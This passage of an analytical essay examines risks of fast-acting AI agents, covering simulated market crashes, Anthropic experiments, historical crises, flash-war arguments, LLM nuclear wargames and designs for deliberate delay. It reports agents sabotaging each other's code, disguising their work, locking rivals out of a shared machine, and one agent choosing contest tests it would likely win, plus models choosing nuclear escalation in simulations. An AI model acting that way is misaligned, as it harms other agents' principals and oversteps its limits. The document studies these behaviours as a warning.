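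A loss limit has to halt an agent's trading rather than force it to sell. When Wang and Saxena used a stop-loss, which automatically sells a position once its loss reaches a set level, 400 of 450 shocks led to a fall of more than half. The first sales pushed other agents past their own limits, and those agents' sales pushed still more past theirs. The rule was meant to protect each investor, but it raised λ for the whole market.

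The trading pause that US exchanges now use for large stocks was not triggered in any of the 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents. The pause rule compares the price with its average over the past five minutes. The agents' orders were spread over four minutes, so the average fell along with the price.

The simulation is simpler than a real market. It had only one stock, and its other traders always knew the true value and kept buying, unlike the buyers in 2010. Some results also depend on how the models happened to answer in a few situations. When Wang and Saxena resampled the answers to account for this, 400 DeepSeek agents still deepened the large crash to between 15.8% and 18.1%. But with 800 Gemini agents, the proportion of runs in which the moderate order crashed the market varied from none to all, so the finding about Gemini is much less certain. Larger markets also need more agents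 to crash. In a market five times as deep, it took 1,500 agents for the headline to cause a crash, which is about 1% of the AI-run accounts that the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026.

### A flooded job queue

Loops and shared habits can cause trouble outside markets too. In one of its August 2026 experiments, Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a system that could handle only a limited number. The agents had no other way to coordinate, and they soon wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, about 20,500 for each of the 117 jobs the system accepted. A person making one request every ten seconds, day and night, would need about nine months to make 2.4 million.

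An agent that asks more often is more likely to be first when a place opens, so each agent has a reason to keep up with the others. But the extra requests don't create more places, and they can slow the system down for everyone. Anthropic doesn't say whether the agents sped up in response to each other or all had the same idea at the start. It attributes such failures mainly to copies of one model thinking alike. It saw the same thing in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the agents could talk but all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment.

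Agents might prevent this by agreeing on rules in a shared forum, although Anthropic cautions that success depends on the agents' instructions and on how willing the model is to cooperate. In the queue, taking turns would have been enough, and the agents could have agreed to that in a few messages.

### Three agents and one codebase

In the second experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of a model conflicting orders. Each had to rewrite the same program, which ran on a shared machine, in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. They had four hours, and Anthropic ran the test 120 times for each model.

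When their work disappeared, agents of every model quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, although they could have guessed that another agent had received a different order. They began to sabotage each other's work, disguise their own, and automate both. Each act of defence looked like an attack to the other side, so it responded with stronger measures.

Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds: force, if one agent shut the others out; passivity, if all but one gave up; truce, if all three agreed to settle; and no settlement, if none of these happened.

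| Model | How the runs ended | When they settled |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Most by force or not at all | Dozens still unsettled after four hours |
| Opus 4.8 | Most settled | Mostly within two hours |
| Mythos Preview | Most settled, some by force and then a truce | Mostly within two hours |
| Mythos 5 | 98% in a truce, some after force | Mostly within two hours |

The 98% figure makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was. It includes some runs in which one agent shut the others out and later restored their access, which Anthropic counted as truces. Anthropic notes that its most capable models often locked out their rivals before resolving the conflict, and that more capable agents can use force sooner. One Mythos Preview agent recognised that a lockout might harm "real colleagues", but weighed this against an endless fight that would leave the program unusable, and saw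 force as a way to end the loop.

The agents stopped fighting when they realised that the others were following different orders and weren't hostile. They left notes for each other on the shared machine, apologised, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to decide. An Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "My peers have behaved with integrity," and admitted that it had not. The agents had a way to communicate but started fighting before they used it. A one-sentence note explaining each agent's task would have taken seconds to write and could have prevented much of the fighting.

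Some Mythos 5 agents settled their conflict with a contest to see which version of the program ran best. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for tests that would seem fair to the others but that it would probably win. The losing agents accepted the result and gave up their assigned task. As a result, two of the three principals didn't get what they had asked for, and nobody had asked them whether they agreed to the contest.

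Anthropic compared different models rather than different speeds, so the experiment can't show how the same agents would have behaved if they had worked more slowly. Its newer models may have settled sooner because they were better at working out what the others wanted. Still, the timings show how little time people would have to step in. Agents could go from a misunderstanding to sabotage, a lockout and a truce within two hours. Three human teams with conflicting orders might have needed that long to arrange a meeting. The agents sometimes used force before reaching a truce, but this did little lasting harm because the winner could restore the others' access. A truce an hour later would have helped much less if the lockout had destroyed the only copy of the others' work.

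## Fast communication in military and diplomatic crises

Deaths in a war cannot be reversed, unlike an agent's loss of access in a lockout. Over the past two centuries, the time it takes for one government's warnings and threats to reach another has fallen from weeks to seconds. Crises from that period offer some evidence on whether faster messages prevent war.

### Fighting that outran the mail

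On June 16, 1812, the British government told Parliament that it would lift its restrictions on neutral countries' trade, one of the main American grievances against Britain. The United States declared war two days later, unaware of the announcement because the news took more than a month to cross the Atlantic.

Slow communication also prolonged the War of 1812. Negotiators signed a peace treaty in Ghent on December 24, 1814, but it allowed fighting until both governments had ratified it, and the US Senate could not approve it until a ship brought the text in February. Fifteen days after the signing, British troops who had not heard of the treaty attacked New Orleans and lost about 2,000 men killed, wounded or captured.

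The Battle of New Orleans is much better evidence that slow messages do harm than the declaration of war in 1812 is. Both governments wanted to end the war by the time they fought at New Orleans, so a telegraph would very likely have prevented the battle. In 1812 the two governments still disagreed. When news of the British concession arrived, commanders on the Canadian border arranged a truce, but President Madison rejected it because Britain still claimed the right to take sailors off American ships. However, the Senate had approved the war by only 19 votes to 13, so earlier news of the concession might have changed the result.

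### The Trent affair and July 1914

In November 1861, during the American Civil War, a US warship stopped the British mail steamer Trent and seized two Confederate envoys. The first Atlantic telegraph cable had failed in 1858 after about three weeks, and the next working one didn't open until 1866, so messages between the two governments had to cross the ocean by ship. News of the seizure took 19 days to reach London, and Britain's demand for the envoys' release took more than two weeks to reach Washington.

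Northern newspapers celebrated the captain, and British ministers drafted an angry reply, which Prince Albert persuaded them to soften. Lord Lyons, the British envoy in Washington, had orders to leave if the Americans did not comply within seven days. He first showed the reply informally to the Secretary of State, which gave the Americans four more days, and they released the captured envoys.

The historian David Paull Nickles examines both the War of 1812 and the Trent affair in *Under the Wire* (2003). He argues that the telegraph's faster pace encouraged more emotional decisions, and that public opinion often pushed governments towards war when a dispute unfolded quickly. The telegraph also shifted decisions from envoys to their foreign ministries, which would have left an envoy like Lyons less freedom to stretch a deadline. But the United States was already fighting one war and had strong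 reasons to avoid a second, so it might have backed down in the Trent affair however fast messages travelled.

By July 1914 the great powers could telegraph each other within hours. Austria-Hungary took 25 days after the murder of the heir to its throne to send Serbia an ultimatum, allowed 48 hours for a reply, and declared war by telegram on July 28. The German Kaiser and the Russian Tsar began telegraphing each other that night, and their first messages crossed. On July 29 a telegram from the Kaiser led the Tsar to call off the general mobilisation of his army, but his ministers and generals persuaded him to order it again the next day. Germany gave Russia 12 hours to stop mobilising and declared war on August 1.

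In *The Culture of Time and Space* (1983), the historian Stephen Kern argues that diplomats in July 1914 could not cope with the volume and speed of telegrams, and that their failure helped cause the First World War. Telegrams also helped at least once, when one delayed Russia's mobilisation by a day. The armies' plans may have mattered more than the speed of communication. Germany planned to defeat France before Russia's slower army was ready, so each day of Russian mobilisation made waiting look more dangerous.

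The crises of 1861 and 1914 fit Schelling's condition for striking first better than the simple idea that peace depends on how many replies can be exchanged before harm occurs. In 1861 London could not have received an answer within its own seven-day deadline, but peace held because neither side had much to gain from a surprise attack. In 1914 war broke out even though there was time for dozens of telegrams. Germany believed that it would lose a great deal by moving late, and telegrams could correct a misunderstanding but not change a railway timetable.

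### Cuba and the hotline

On October 26, 1962, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered to withdraw his missiles from Cuba if the United States promised not to invade. His letter took about 12 hours to get through, and he issued a tougher demand before President Kennedy had answered. On October 27, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's permission, killing the pilot. On October 28, the Soviet government broadcast its acceptance of a deal over the radio to save time.

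The hotline that the American and Soviet governments set up in 1963 used teleprinters, not telephones, so each leader could write in his own language and think before answering. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked the US Navy ship Liberty. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards the ship to investigate, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake the flights for an attack.

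Delays in exchanging letters made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous, but having time to decide probably made it safer. Kennedy learned of the missiles six days before he announced a blockade, and he said afterwards that he and his advisers would probably have chosen less prudently if they had had to act in the first 24 hours.

None of these cases can establish what effect speed has, because nobody can observe how the 1861 crisis would have gone with a working cable. The telegraph spread at the same time as railways, mass newspapers and conscript armies, any of which could have changed how crises ended. Historians also mostly study famous crises, so it is easy to overlook border incidents that a telegram resolved within a day and quarrels that faded while the mail was at sea. Comparing many disputes between the same capitals before and after a cable linked them would be a better test,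 though the spread of newspapers and railways would still make the effect of speed hard to isolate.

### The flash-war argument

In all these crises, people decided when to fight. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military AI, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that he fears a "flash war" if machines make that decision. Automated forces would respond to each other so quickly that people would struggle to control the escalation. The name comes from the flash crash of 2010.

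In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) start by arguing that competition gives armed forces a reason to hand decisions to software even if they would rather not, because a drone that waits for a person to approve each shot will tend to lose to one that doesn't. Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, said in 2016 that the country would delegate lethal decisions only where events move faster than human reactions, as in cyber warfare, but admitted that a less scrupulous rival might force it to reconsider.

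Suppose two rivals station swarms of armed drones close together during a crisis. Each swarm's software has a fraction of a second to respond to signs of an attack, because a swarm that waits may not survive. One swarm could mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket's flame and open fire. The other would then face a real attack and fire back, and the fighting would spread before any leader heard of it. Neither side could have tested this encounter in advance.

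During the Cold War, people had time to catch false alarms because missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took several hours. Altmann and Sauer mention warning systems that reported a nuclear attack because of sunlight on clouds, or because someone had accidentally fed in a training tape. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw an attack on his screen and correctly reported it as a malfunction.

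A human check can greatly reduce how often false alarms get through. If two swarms each produce one false alarm a year and a human check catches 99 out of 100, one gets through every 50 years on average. If the swarms react too fast for anyone to check, one gets through every six months on average, even though the swarms make no more mistakes than before.

Stock exchanges limit this kind of damage with circuit breakers, which halt trading. In a 2018 article published in part by CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank, Scharre points out that battlefields have no circuit breakers. Altmann and Sauer add that there is no authority above states to impose them.

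In an essay for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva imagine two states that use AI agents in cyber conflict. The attacking agent learns that more aggressive attacks get it into more networks. The defending agent learns that striking back works better than patching security holes, and each then gives the other more reason to escalate.

### Reasons to doubt it

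This argument holds only if states give up control of the decisions they care about most. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, doubts that they will. Leaders want to decide whether a conflict escalates, and armed forces want weapons that work, so both have reasons to distrust software that nobody can test fully. He expects the temptation to give up control to depend on how sure a state is that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack. A state can wait for a human decision if it trusts its submarines to survive, but may not be able to if it fears losing everything in the first hour.

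Lindsay is more sceptical still. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), he jokes that war at machine speed is ten years away and always will be, and points to armed forces that became harder to coordinate as they relied more on information systems. His objection concerns military organisations as much as technology, so the enormous improvements in AI since then don't fully address it.

Faster software can also give people more time to decide. If software confirms or rules out a missile launch in one minute instead of five, and the missile takes 20 minutes to arrive, a leader has 19 minutes to decide instead of 15. Horowitz thinks that faster detection could reduce the pressure for a hasty response, provided that operators don't trust the software too much. However, *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), an assessment of how smaller wars might draw in great powers, rates escalation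 that outpaces diplomacy as likely in the longer run. It allows that AI-assisted communication and early warning could offset or even reverse the effect if governments adopt them in time.

Keeping forces slow can also invite an attack. If one side's drones wait two minutes for permission to fire and the other's do not, the automated side gains more from a surprise attack, so it needs less suspicion of the other to launch one. Two slow forces may be safer than two fast ones, but a slow force facing a fast one could be more dangerous than either.

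Horowitz concedes that there is almost no evidence to decide between these views, because armed forces have only begun to combine AI with nuclear systems. He concludes that confident nuclear states will avoid the most dangerous uses. That seems right for submarines and missiles, but it is less reassuring for cyber weapons and small drones, where waiting is riskier and each decision seems less grave.

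### A war game with people

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known wargame of such a crisis, run by the American research organisation RAND. Participants played out a future conflict in East Asia in which China, the United States, Japan and South Korea all used many autonomous systems. Junichi Fukuda recounts the moves in a 2020 article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation.

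In the wargame, Japan and the United States held naval exercises with their missile defences set to full autonomy, and China only watched. On the advice of its AI, China then sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the Americans. After the blockade failed, China turned to submarine warfare, sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship and shot down uncrewed aircraft hunting its submarines. Japan and the United States responded by sinking a crewed submarine, which caused the first loss of life in the game. China then launched a full-scale missile attack on their fleets.

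RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. In Fukuda's account, other causes mattered more. The Americans couldn't tell what the AI-directed blockade was for, and attacking machines seemed like a minor step to China because nobody died. The United States and Japan kept people in charge of decisions and put machines in the line of fire, which RAND considers the less escalatory combination, but this left the initiative to China.

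A single game with one group of players can show that a path to war is possible, but not how likely it is. To isolate the effect of speed, RAND would have had to replay the same crisis many times with slower systems.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can rerun a simulated crisis cheaply by replacing the human players with language models. In an early example, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had eight agents, all running on the same model, each lead an invented country for 14 simulated days. The agents chose from 27 actions, ranging from sending a message to a nuclear strike. All five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, according to Stanford HAI, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The worst was the only one not trained on human feedback. All five models are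 now long out of date, and the tendency to escalate depends partly on the setup. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two simple changes any user could make reduced escalation substantially.

Newer models still escalate. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

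Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the simulation's random accidents escalated its already extreme choices. No model picked any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when losing badly. Threats led the other side to escalate more often than to back down.

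Payne varied time pressure but not the speed of messages. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost every time and used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games. When the scenario set a final turn, it won 75% of the time and used tactical nuclear weapons in every game. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so other differences between the scenarios may explain part of the change.

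The models could signal but could hardly negotiate, because both sides chose their signal and their action in the same step. A leader therefore read a threat too late to prevent the action that came with it. This limit came from the turn structure rather than the models' speed. Payne notes that Kennedy's advisers spoke about 260,000 words in 43 hours of recorded meetings, and GPT-6 Astra could write that many in about two hours at its standard speed. Letting the two leaders exchange 20 messages between signal and action in half of the games would test the effect of communication.

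*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) came closer to such a test. In each period, agents chose to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. The payoffs were ranked as in a prisoner's dilemma. Four models (GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, a Claude Sonnet model and a Gemini model) played each version 20 times.

| Version | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two agents, no messages | 65% |
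| Two agents, with messages | 42.5% |
| Three agents, no messages | 81.3% |
| Two agents, no messages, told that the game has ten periods | 100% |

Chupilkin attributes the drop in the second row to signalling and reciprocity, but the timing of the wars suggests an odder explanation. Agents could read each other's messages only from the second period on, yet nearly all the wars, with or without messages, began in the first. The content of the messages therefore cannot explain most of the difference. Agents seem to have been more willing to wait when they expected to be able to talk later, which would be a benefit of having a channel, whatever its speed.

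The last row can be consistent with the 60-second games in which students cooperated almost to the end, because the students could retaliate within a second, while here one attack ended the game before the other side could respond.

Other recent studies measure only what models tend to recommend. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios, varying the countries and wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons between 8% and 23% of the time. When asked the same question five times, they gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) scripted the first nine rounds of a crisis and asked models only for the tenth move. Some models recommended a nuclear strike far less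 often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

Nobody replies to the model in these tests, so they can't show whether faster communication would help. They are still relevant to fast exchanges between such models, because an opponent can't learn much from a model's last move if the model's choice depends on the language of the prompt or changes from one run to the next. None of these experiments, with people or with models, varied how quickly messages travelled.

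### New channels and agreed signals

Governments have started to build channels without waiting for better evidence. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a line for AI incidents and hold regular talks on AI's risks (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). They also agreed to speed up their work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, and argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before the first emergency. Their organisation, the Institute for Security and Technology, is also developing CATALINK, a communication system meant to keep working during a conflict.

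An incident hotline between officials is only as fast as the officials using it. If two drone swarms are 2 kilometres apart and can fly at 40 metres per second, one can reach the other in 50 seconds, before anyone has picked up a phone. At 50 kilometres the flight takes 21 minutes, about as long as the flights of some nuclear missiles in the Cold War, when officers had time to double-check warnings. Even if a hotline is too slow to prevent the first clash, it might still prevent another.

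Horowitz proposes an agreement on autonomous incidents, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. Their warships had been manoeuvring dangerously close to each other, and the agreement set rules for these encounters, including standard signals for announcing what a ship was about to do. Horowitz thinks it mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict. For autonomous systems, he suggests that states tell each other about deployments and about what the systems do. He sees this as difficult because nobody can tell from the outside how autonomous a drone is, and because details that reassure a rival may also help it improve its own weapons.

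Boulanin and colleagues want common rules for how AI agents behave when they meet, and neutral test environments where models from different companies can interact before deployment. Such tests would partly address Altmann and Sauer's complaint that nobody can rehearse an encounter between rival systems, although armed forces are unlikely to hand over their real software.

Rules like these could include a short radio code that means "malfunction, standing down". Machines could send and read it in milliseconds, so there would be time to use it even during the 50-second flight. But an attacker could send the same code to make its victim hesitate, so the swarm would also have to turn around, and the other side's software would have to hold fire long enough to detect the turn.

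## Human pace and deliberate delay

A drone swarm takes 50 seconds to fly 2 kilometres, which is too little time for people to make decisions. In business, people often have time to check on their AI agents, but the agents write more than anyone can read.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in October, reports that by August the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. According to the study's departmental estimates, discussed in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026), a week of agent output would take 12 hours to read in marketing, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance, and 424 in engineering and research, more than the 168 hours in a week. The estimates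 assume a reading speed of 250 words a minute, so the engineering and research figure corresponds to about 6.4 million words.

Nobody needs to read all of that, since tests can check much of the code. Anthropic also uses agents far more than most companies do. But waiting for human input already causes 80% of the delays in Claude sessions, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*. The agents make everything sound equally urgent. One engineer compared them to a child who shouts "I need my juice box opened and it's an emergency" with as much alarm as a child who is bleeding. Some employees have therefore built agents that sort the other agents' requests.

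### Deals nobody has read

When agents deal with outsiders, the unread text may include a contract. The 20-round negotiation timed earlier produced 20,000 words, which take a person 80 minutes to read. The agents wrote them in 14 minutes at medium effort, or 1 minute 42 seconds in the fastest mode. A person reading full time could get through 30 such negotiations in a 40-hour week. In the same time, one pair of agents could complete about 170 at medium effort, or about 1,400 in the fastest mode.

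Mistakes also become harder to correct. If an agent misunderstands an instruction and its principal checks on it once a day, the agent can close about 100 bad deals before anyone notices, or about 850 in the fastest mode.

Consent is a subtler problem. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) draws on Thomas Hobbes's idea that a person who authorises a representative is bound by what the representative agrees to. By that standard, a principal has consented to every purchase an agent makes within its instructions. But when thousands of agents deal with each other, they also settle on going prices and standard terms that no principal agreed to.

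Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) expect an economy of AI agents. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, they argue that agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so people will often be unable to supervise them in real time and will have to set limits in advance. They also expect "high-frequency negotiation", in which agents haggle faster and faster because each user wants the best deal. They worry most that a crash among agents could spread to everyone else.

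One proposal from Tomašev and colleagues is to give agents their own currency. Agents could then trade with each other at full speed, and problems would spread to ordinary money only where someone exchanges one currency for the other, perhaps under human supervision. They admit that a completely sealed agent economy would be useless, and that no single company or government can decide how separate it should be.

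Slowing a process down doesn't make it safer if nobody watches it. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found a textbook about flies listed on Amazon for $23.7 million. Two booksellers' programs had each been setting a price based on the other's. By Eisen's account, one charged slightly less than its rival, the other charged 27% more, and they updated about once a day. At that pace, a starting price of $100 would take 52 days to reach $23.7 million, while agents that took 20 seconds per round would get there in 17 minutes. The slower pace gave the booksellers weeks to notice the problem, but they didn't notice it.

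### Slowing one step and leaving the rest fast

Markets and consumer law already use several kinds of deliberate delay. They differ in which step they slow down.

| Delay | What it slows | What stays fast |
|---|---|---|
| Batch auction | Completing trades | Sending and withdrawing orders |
| Speed bump | Orders on their way to the exchange | The exchange's own price updates |
| Trading halt | All trades, for a set time | News, messages and often new orders |
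| Rate limit | The number of requests | Each single request |
| Waiting period | The moment a deal becomes binding | The negotiation |

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then matches them all at one price. Suppose a trader offers a share for £10.00, and news makes it worth £10.02. A's order to buy it reaches the exchange a microsecond before B's. Under continuous trading, A gets the share. In a batch auction, B can win by bidding £10.01 against A's £10.00, and their competition pushes the price towards £10.02. The trader who made the offer also has a twentieth of a second, on average, to withdraw it.

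A's lead still matters if a batch ends between the two orders. *Libra* (2019) gives the chance that both orders land in the same batch as (L − d)/L, where L is the length of the batch and d is the gap between the orders. For a gap of one microsecond and a batch of a tenth of a second, the chance is 99.999%. The lead therefore matters in one race out of 100,000, so it is hardly worth paying for.

Language-model agents would need much longer batches. An agent at medium effort takes about 18 seconds longer per message than one in the fastest mode. Their offers would fall in the same batch only 10% of the time with 20-second batches, and 97% of the time with ten-minute batches. A customer who looks at offers every ten minutes would therefore remove most of the advantage of replying first.

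### Evidence from Taiwan

The Taiwan Stock Exchange held auctions every five seconds until March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compares the exchange's 100 largest stocks with Korean stocks to separate the effect of the switch from that of the pandemic, which hit markets everywhere at about the same time. After the switch, traders who posted prices lost more to others who traded against them before they could update their prices. Trading became more expensive overall, as Budish and colleagues' theory predicts. Costs rose in the busiest stocks but did not change on balance in the less active ones.

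A later study of the same switch, Aldridge's *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), instead reports that continuous trading made small and mid-sized stocks easier to trade and their prices more accurate, though individual investors in smaller stocks lost more. Prices in an auction market can't respond to news until the next auction, and this delay seems to do the most harm where trades are rare. The World Federation of Exchanges' *Why Do Most Markets Trade Continuously Rather Than in Auctions?* presents the switch as a clear success for continuous trading. However, exchanges earn money from trading volume, which Indriawan and colleagues found rose after the switch. This incentive also helps explain why, as *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) notes, no major exchange has adopted frequent batch auctions.

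Batch intervals long enough to end a speed race may be too short to stop a crash. In a letter to the CFTC, Budish, Cramton and Shim argued that batching would make small flash crashes less likely because more people would be willing to post offers. *From Walras' auctioneer to continuous time double auctions* (2015) calculates that auctions would have to be between five minutes and an hour apart to noticeably reduce the effect of a large order. The order that fed the 2010 crash was large in this sense, so auctions every tenth of a second would probably have done little to absorb it.

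### Bumps, halts, limits and waiting periods

The American exchange IEX delays every incoming order by 350 microseconds. If one trader's order is a microsecond ahead of another's, it is still ahead after the delay, so the order of arrival doesn't change. The delay helps because IEX's own view of prices elsewhere isn't delayed, so it can adjust some of its customers' standing orders before a fast trader's order arrives. A similar delay could help a principal whose agent posts standing offers, if the agent learned of price changes before anyone could accept an old offer.

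Trading halts, like the five-second pause in 2010, stop everyone at once. They give people time to find out what is happening, but they also prevent urgent sales. According to TaiwanPlus' *Taiwan Stock Exchange Eases Trading Rules To Boost Liquidity*, Taiwan's exchange has shortened its cooling-off periods after investors complained that they couldn't adjust their holdings during a sell-off, although analysts warned of larger price swings.

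A rate limit suits problems like the one in Anthropic's job queue, where agents sent up to 30 requests a second. A limit of one request every ten seconds would have cut that traffic by a factor of 300. The limit should count requests to the queue but not messages between agents, because the agents need those messages to agree on taking turns. All of a principal's agents should share one limit, or the principal could get around it by running more copies.

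Waiting periods let negotiators work at any speed but delay when the deal becomes binding. American consumers can cancel many door-to-door purchases within three business days, and EU consumers can return most goods bought online within 14 days. Between firms, a free right to cancel can be abused. Suppose a buyer agrees to pay $90, and a day later the market price is equally likely to be $85 or $95. If it is $85, the buyer cancels and the seller has to sell to someone else at that price. On average the seller gets $87.50, which is $2.50 less than if the deal had been binding. If cancelling forfeits a $5 deposit, the buyer gains nothing by cancelling when the price falls to $85, but an agent that bought the wrong thing can still cancel for $5.

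### What waiting does to people

The best evidence that a pause can keep a deal from failing comes from the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but people often reject low ones.

Grimm and Mengel (2011), in *Let Me Sleep on It*, made some players wait about ten minutes before answering. Players who answered at once accepted fewer than 20% of low offers, while those who waited accepted 60% to 80%. The offers were the same, so the delay seems to have changed people's minds, most likely because their anger faded.

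A longer pause had a weaker effect in *Cooling Off in Negotiations* (2015), a large internet experiment by Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz. A 24-hour wait reduced rejections among players dividing tickets for a lottery with large prizes, but not among those dividing cash. Cooling off may therefore work better when people have more to lose by refusing, though the lottery version also added an element of chance.

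Time pressure tends to have the opposite effect. Sutter, Kocher and Strauß found in 2003 that players with a tight time limit rejected more offers at first, but the difference disappeared as they gained experience. Carnevale and Lawler found in 1986 that time pressure in negotiations over several issues led to worse deals among people told to pursue their own interests, but not among people told to cooperate. So time pressure does the most harm to inexperienced negotiators and rivals, and a pause gives both a chance to reconsider.

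### Why a pause may do nothing for an agent

These results depend on a change in people while they wait. A language model computes its reply from its input text. If an agent receives an insulting offer and the system delays its reply by ten minutes, the model still works from the same text afterward, so the delay has no cooling-off effect.

A model may act as if it were angry because it learned from text written by angry people. If the prompt says that a day has passed, the model might also imitate someone who has had a day to calm down. Researchers could test this by having agents play the ultimatum game with the same offers, changing only the timestamps on the messages in some games and only the real waiting time in others. If only the timestamps affect how the agents play, an operator could get the full benefit of a cooling-off period without a real delay.

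Delay can help an agent that uses the time to reason further, check an offer against its principal's records or get an explanation from the other side. A second copy of the agent that hasn't read the other side's argument could also review the deal. But an hour of silence alone would not have cleared up the misunderstanding in Anthropic's experiment with conflicting orders.

Delay in the wrong place can do harm. For example, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 agents exploited each other more when their reactions took several seconds to arrive.

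### Fast messages, slow irreversible steps

These findings suggest letting agents talk, notice problems and take reversible steps as fast as they can, but delaying steps that are hard to undo. On a shared server, an agent could throttle a rival's account immediately but would have to give ten minutes' notice before deleting it. At medium effort, the two agents could exchange 29 messages in that time. The notice would also go to their principals, who could stop the deletion.

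This design keeps most of the benefits of speed because the agents still negotiate in minutes and catch cheating in seconds, losing time only on a few dangerous steps. The delay can also help when the agents' messages aren't believable. If the notice period gives the victim time to copy its work elsewhere, a surprise attack is worth less, and fear alone is less likely to make either agent strike first.

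A principal can estimate whether a delay is worth its cost. The average saving is

chance of a mistake × share of mistakes the delay catches × damage per mistake.

Suppose 2% of supply cutoffs are mistakes, each mistaken cutoff does $50,000 of damage, and an hour's notice prevents half of them. The notice saves an average of $500 per cutoff, so it is worthwhile if the delay costs less than that. For a $22 purchase with the same error rates, it saves at most 22 cents. Delays should therefore apply only above some level of harm. Because an agent could still cause a large loss through thousands of small purchases, the threshold must also apply to its total spending over a day.

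Waiting is sometimes the more dangerous choice. If the number of machines infected by malicious software doubles every minute, it grows about 1,000-fold during a ten-minute wait. But an exception for emergencies would encourage agents to declare one whenever the delay was inconvenient. A better rule lets an agent disconnect an infected machine at once, because it can reconnect the machine later, but makes it wait before erasing the disk. In some emergencies, every option is irreversible. A system that controls a hospital's power can't undo a death by restoring the current, so it needs advance permission to act immediately, but only in named situations.

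### Slowing down alone

A principal who adopts delays while rivals do not may lose business. In Microsoft's simulated market, customers' agents usually took the first proposal they received, so a supplier who had a person approve every quote would rarely have made a sale. Armed forces also risk losing to faster rivals, with more at stake.

How far one party can solve this depends on who controls the agents. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish systems run by one organisation, systems where several organisations share rules, and open environments where nobody is in charge. A company can impose a waiting period on all its own agents. Two companies can write one into their contract, and a marketplace can require one of all its members, so that nobody loses by complying. On the open internet,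 no one can require a waiting period, and a careful agent may have to refuse deals with counterparties that demand an immediate binding commitment.

Some delays, such as a buyer's decision to wait for several offers, don't depend on the other side. A firm can also slow its attacks while keeping its defences fast, for example by requiring two people to approve a lockout but making backups every few seconds. The firm gives up the chance to win by surprise, but it can still respond quickly if a rival starts deleting its files.

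### Rushing to beat the halt

People who know that a halt is coming may hurry to act before it. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that stopped stock trading for 15 minutes if a leading index fell 5%, and for the rest of the day if it fell 7%. On January 7, the index fell 5% within the first 15 minutes. When trading resumed, the loss reached 7% in about two minutes. Regulators suspended the rule that evening, after the fourth trading day it was in force. The rule gave investors who feared being locked in a reason to sell quickly, but prices were already falling for other reasons, so nobody can say how much of the drop came from those investors.

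Agents could react to such a rule much faster, and copies of one model might all do so at the same moment. The risk of a rush is greatest when one trigger stops everyone. It is lower with a notice period that begins when an agent requests a particular step, because the wait is the same whenever the agent asks. Batch auctions share this advantage, since another auction always follows. Announcing the start date of a notice period could still set off one last rush, so operators would do better to introduce it without warning.

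### Approving a finished deal

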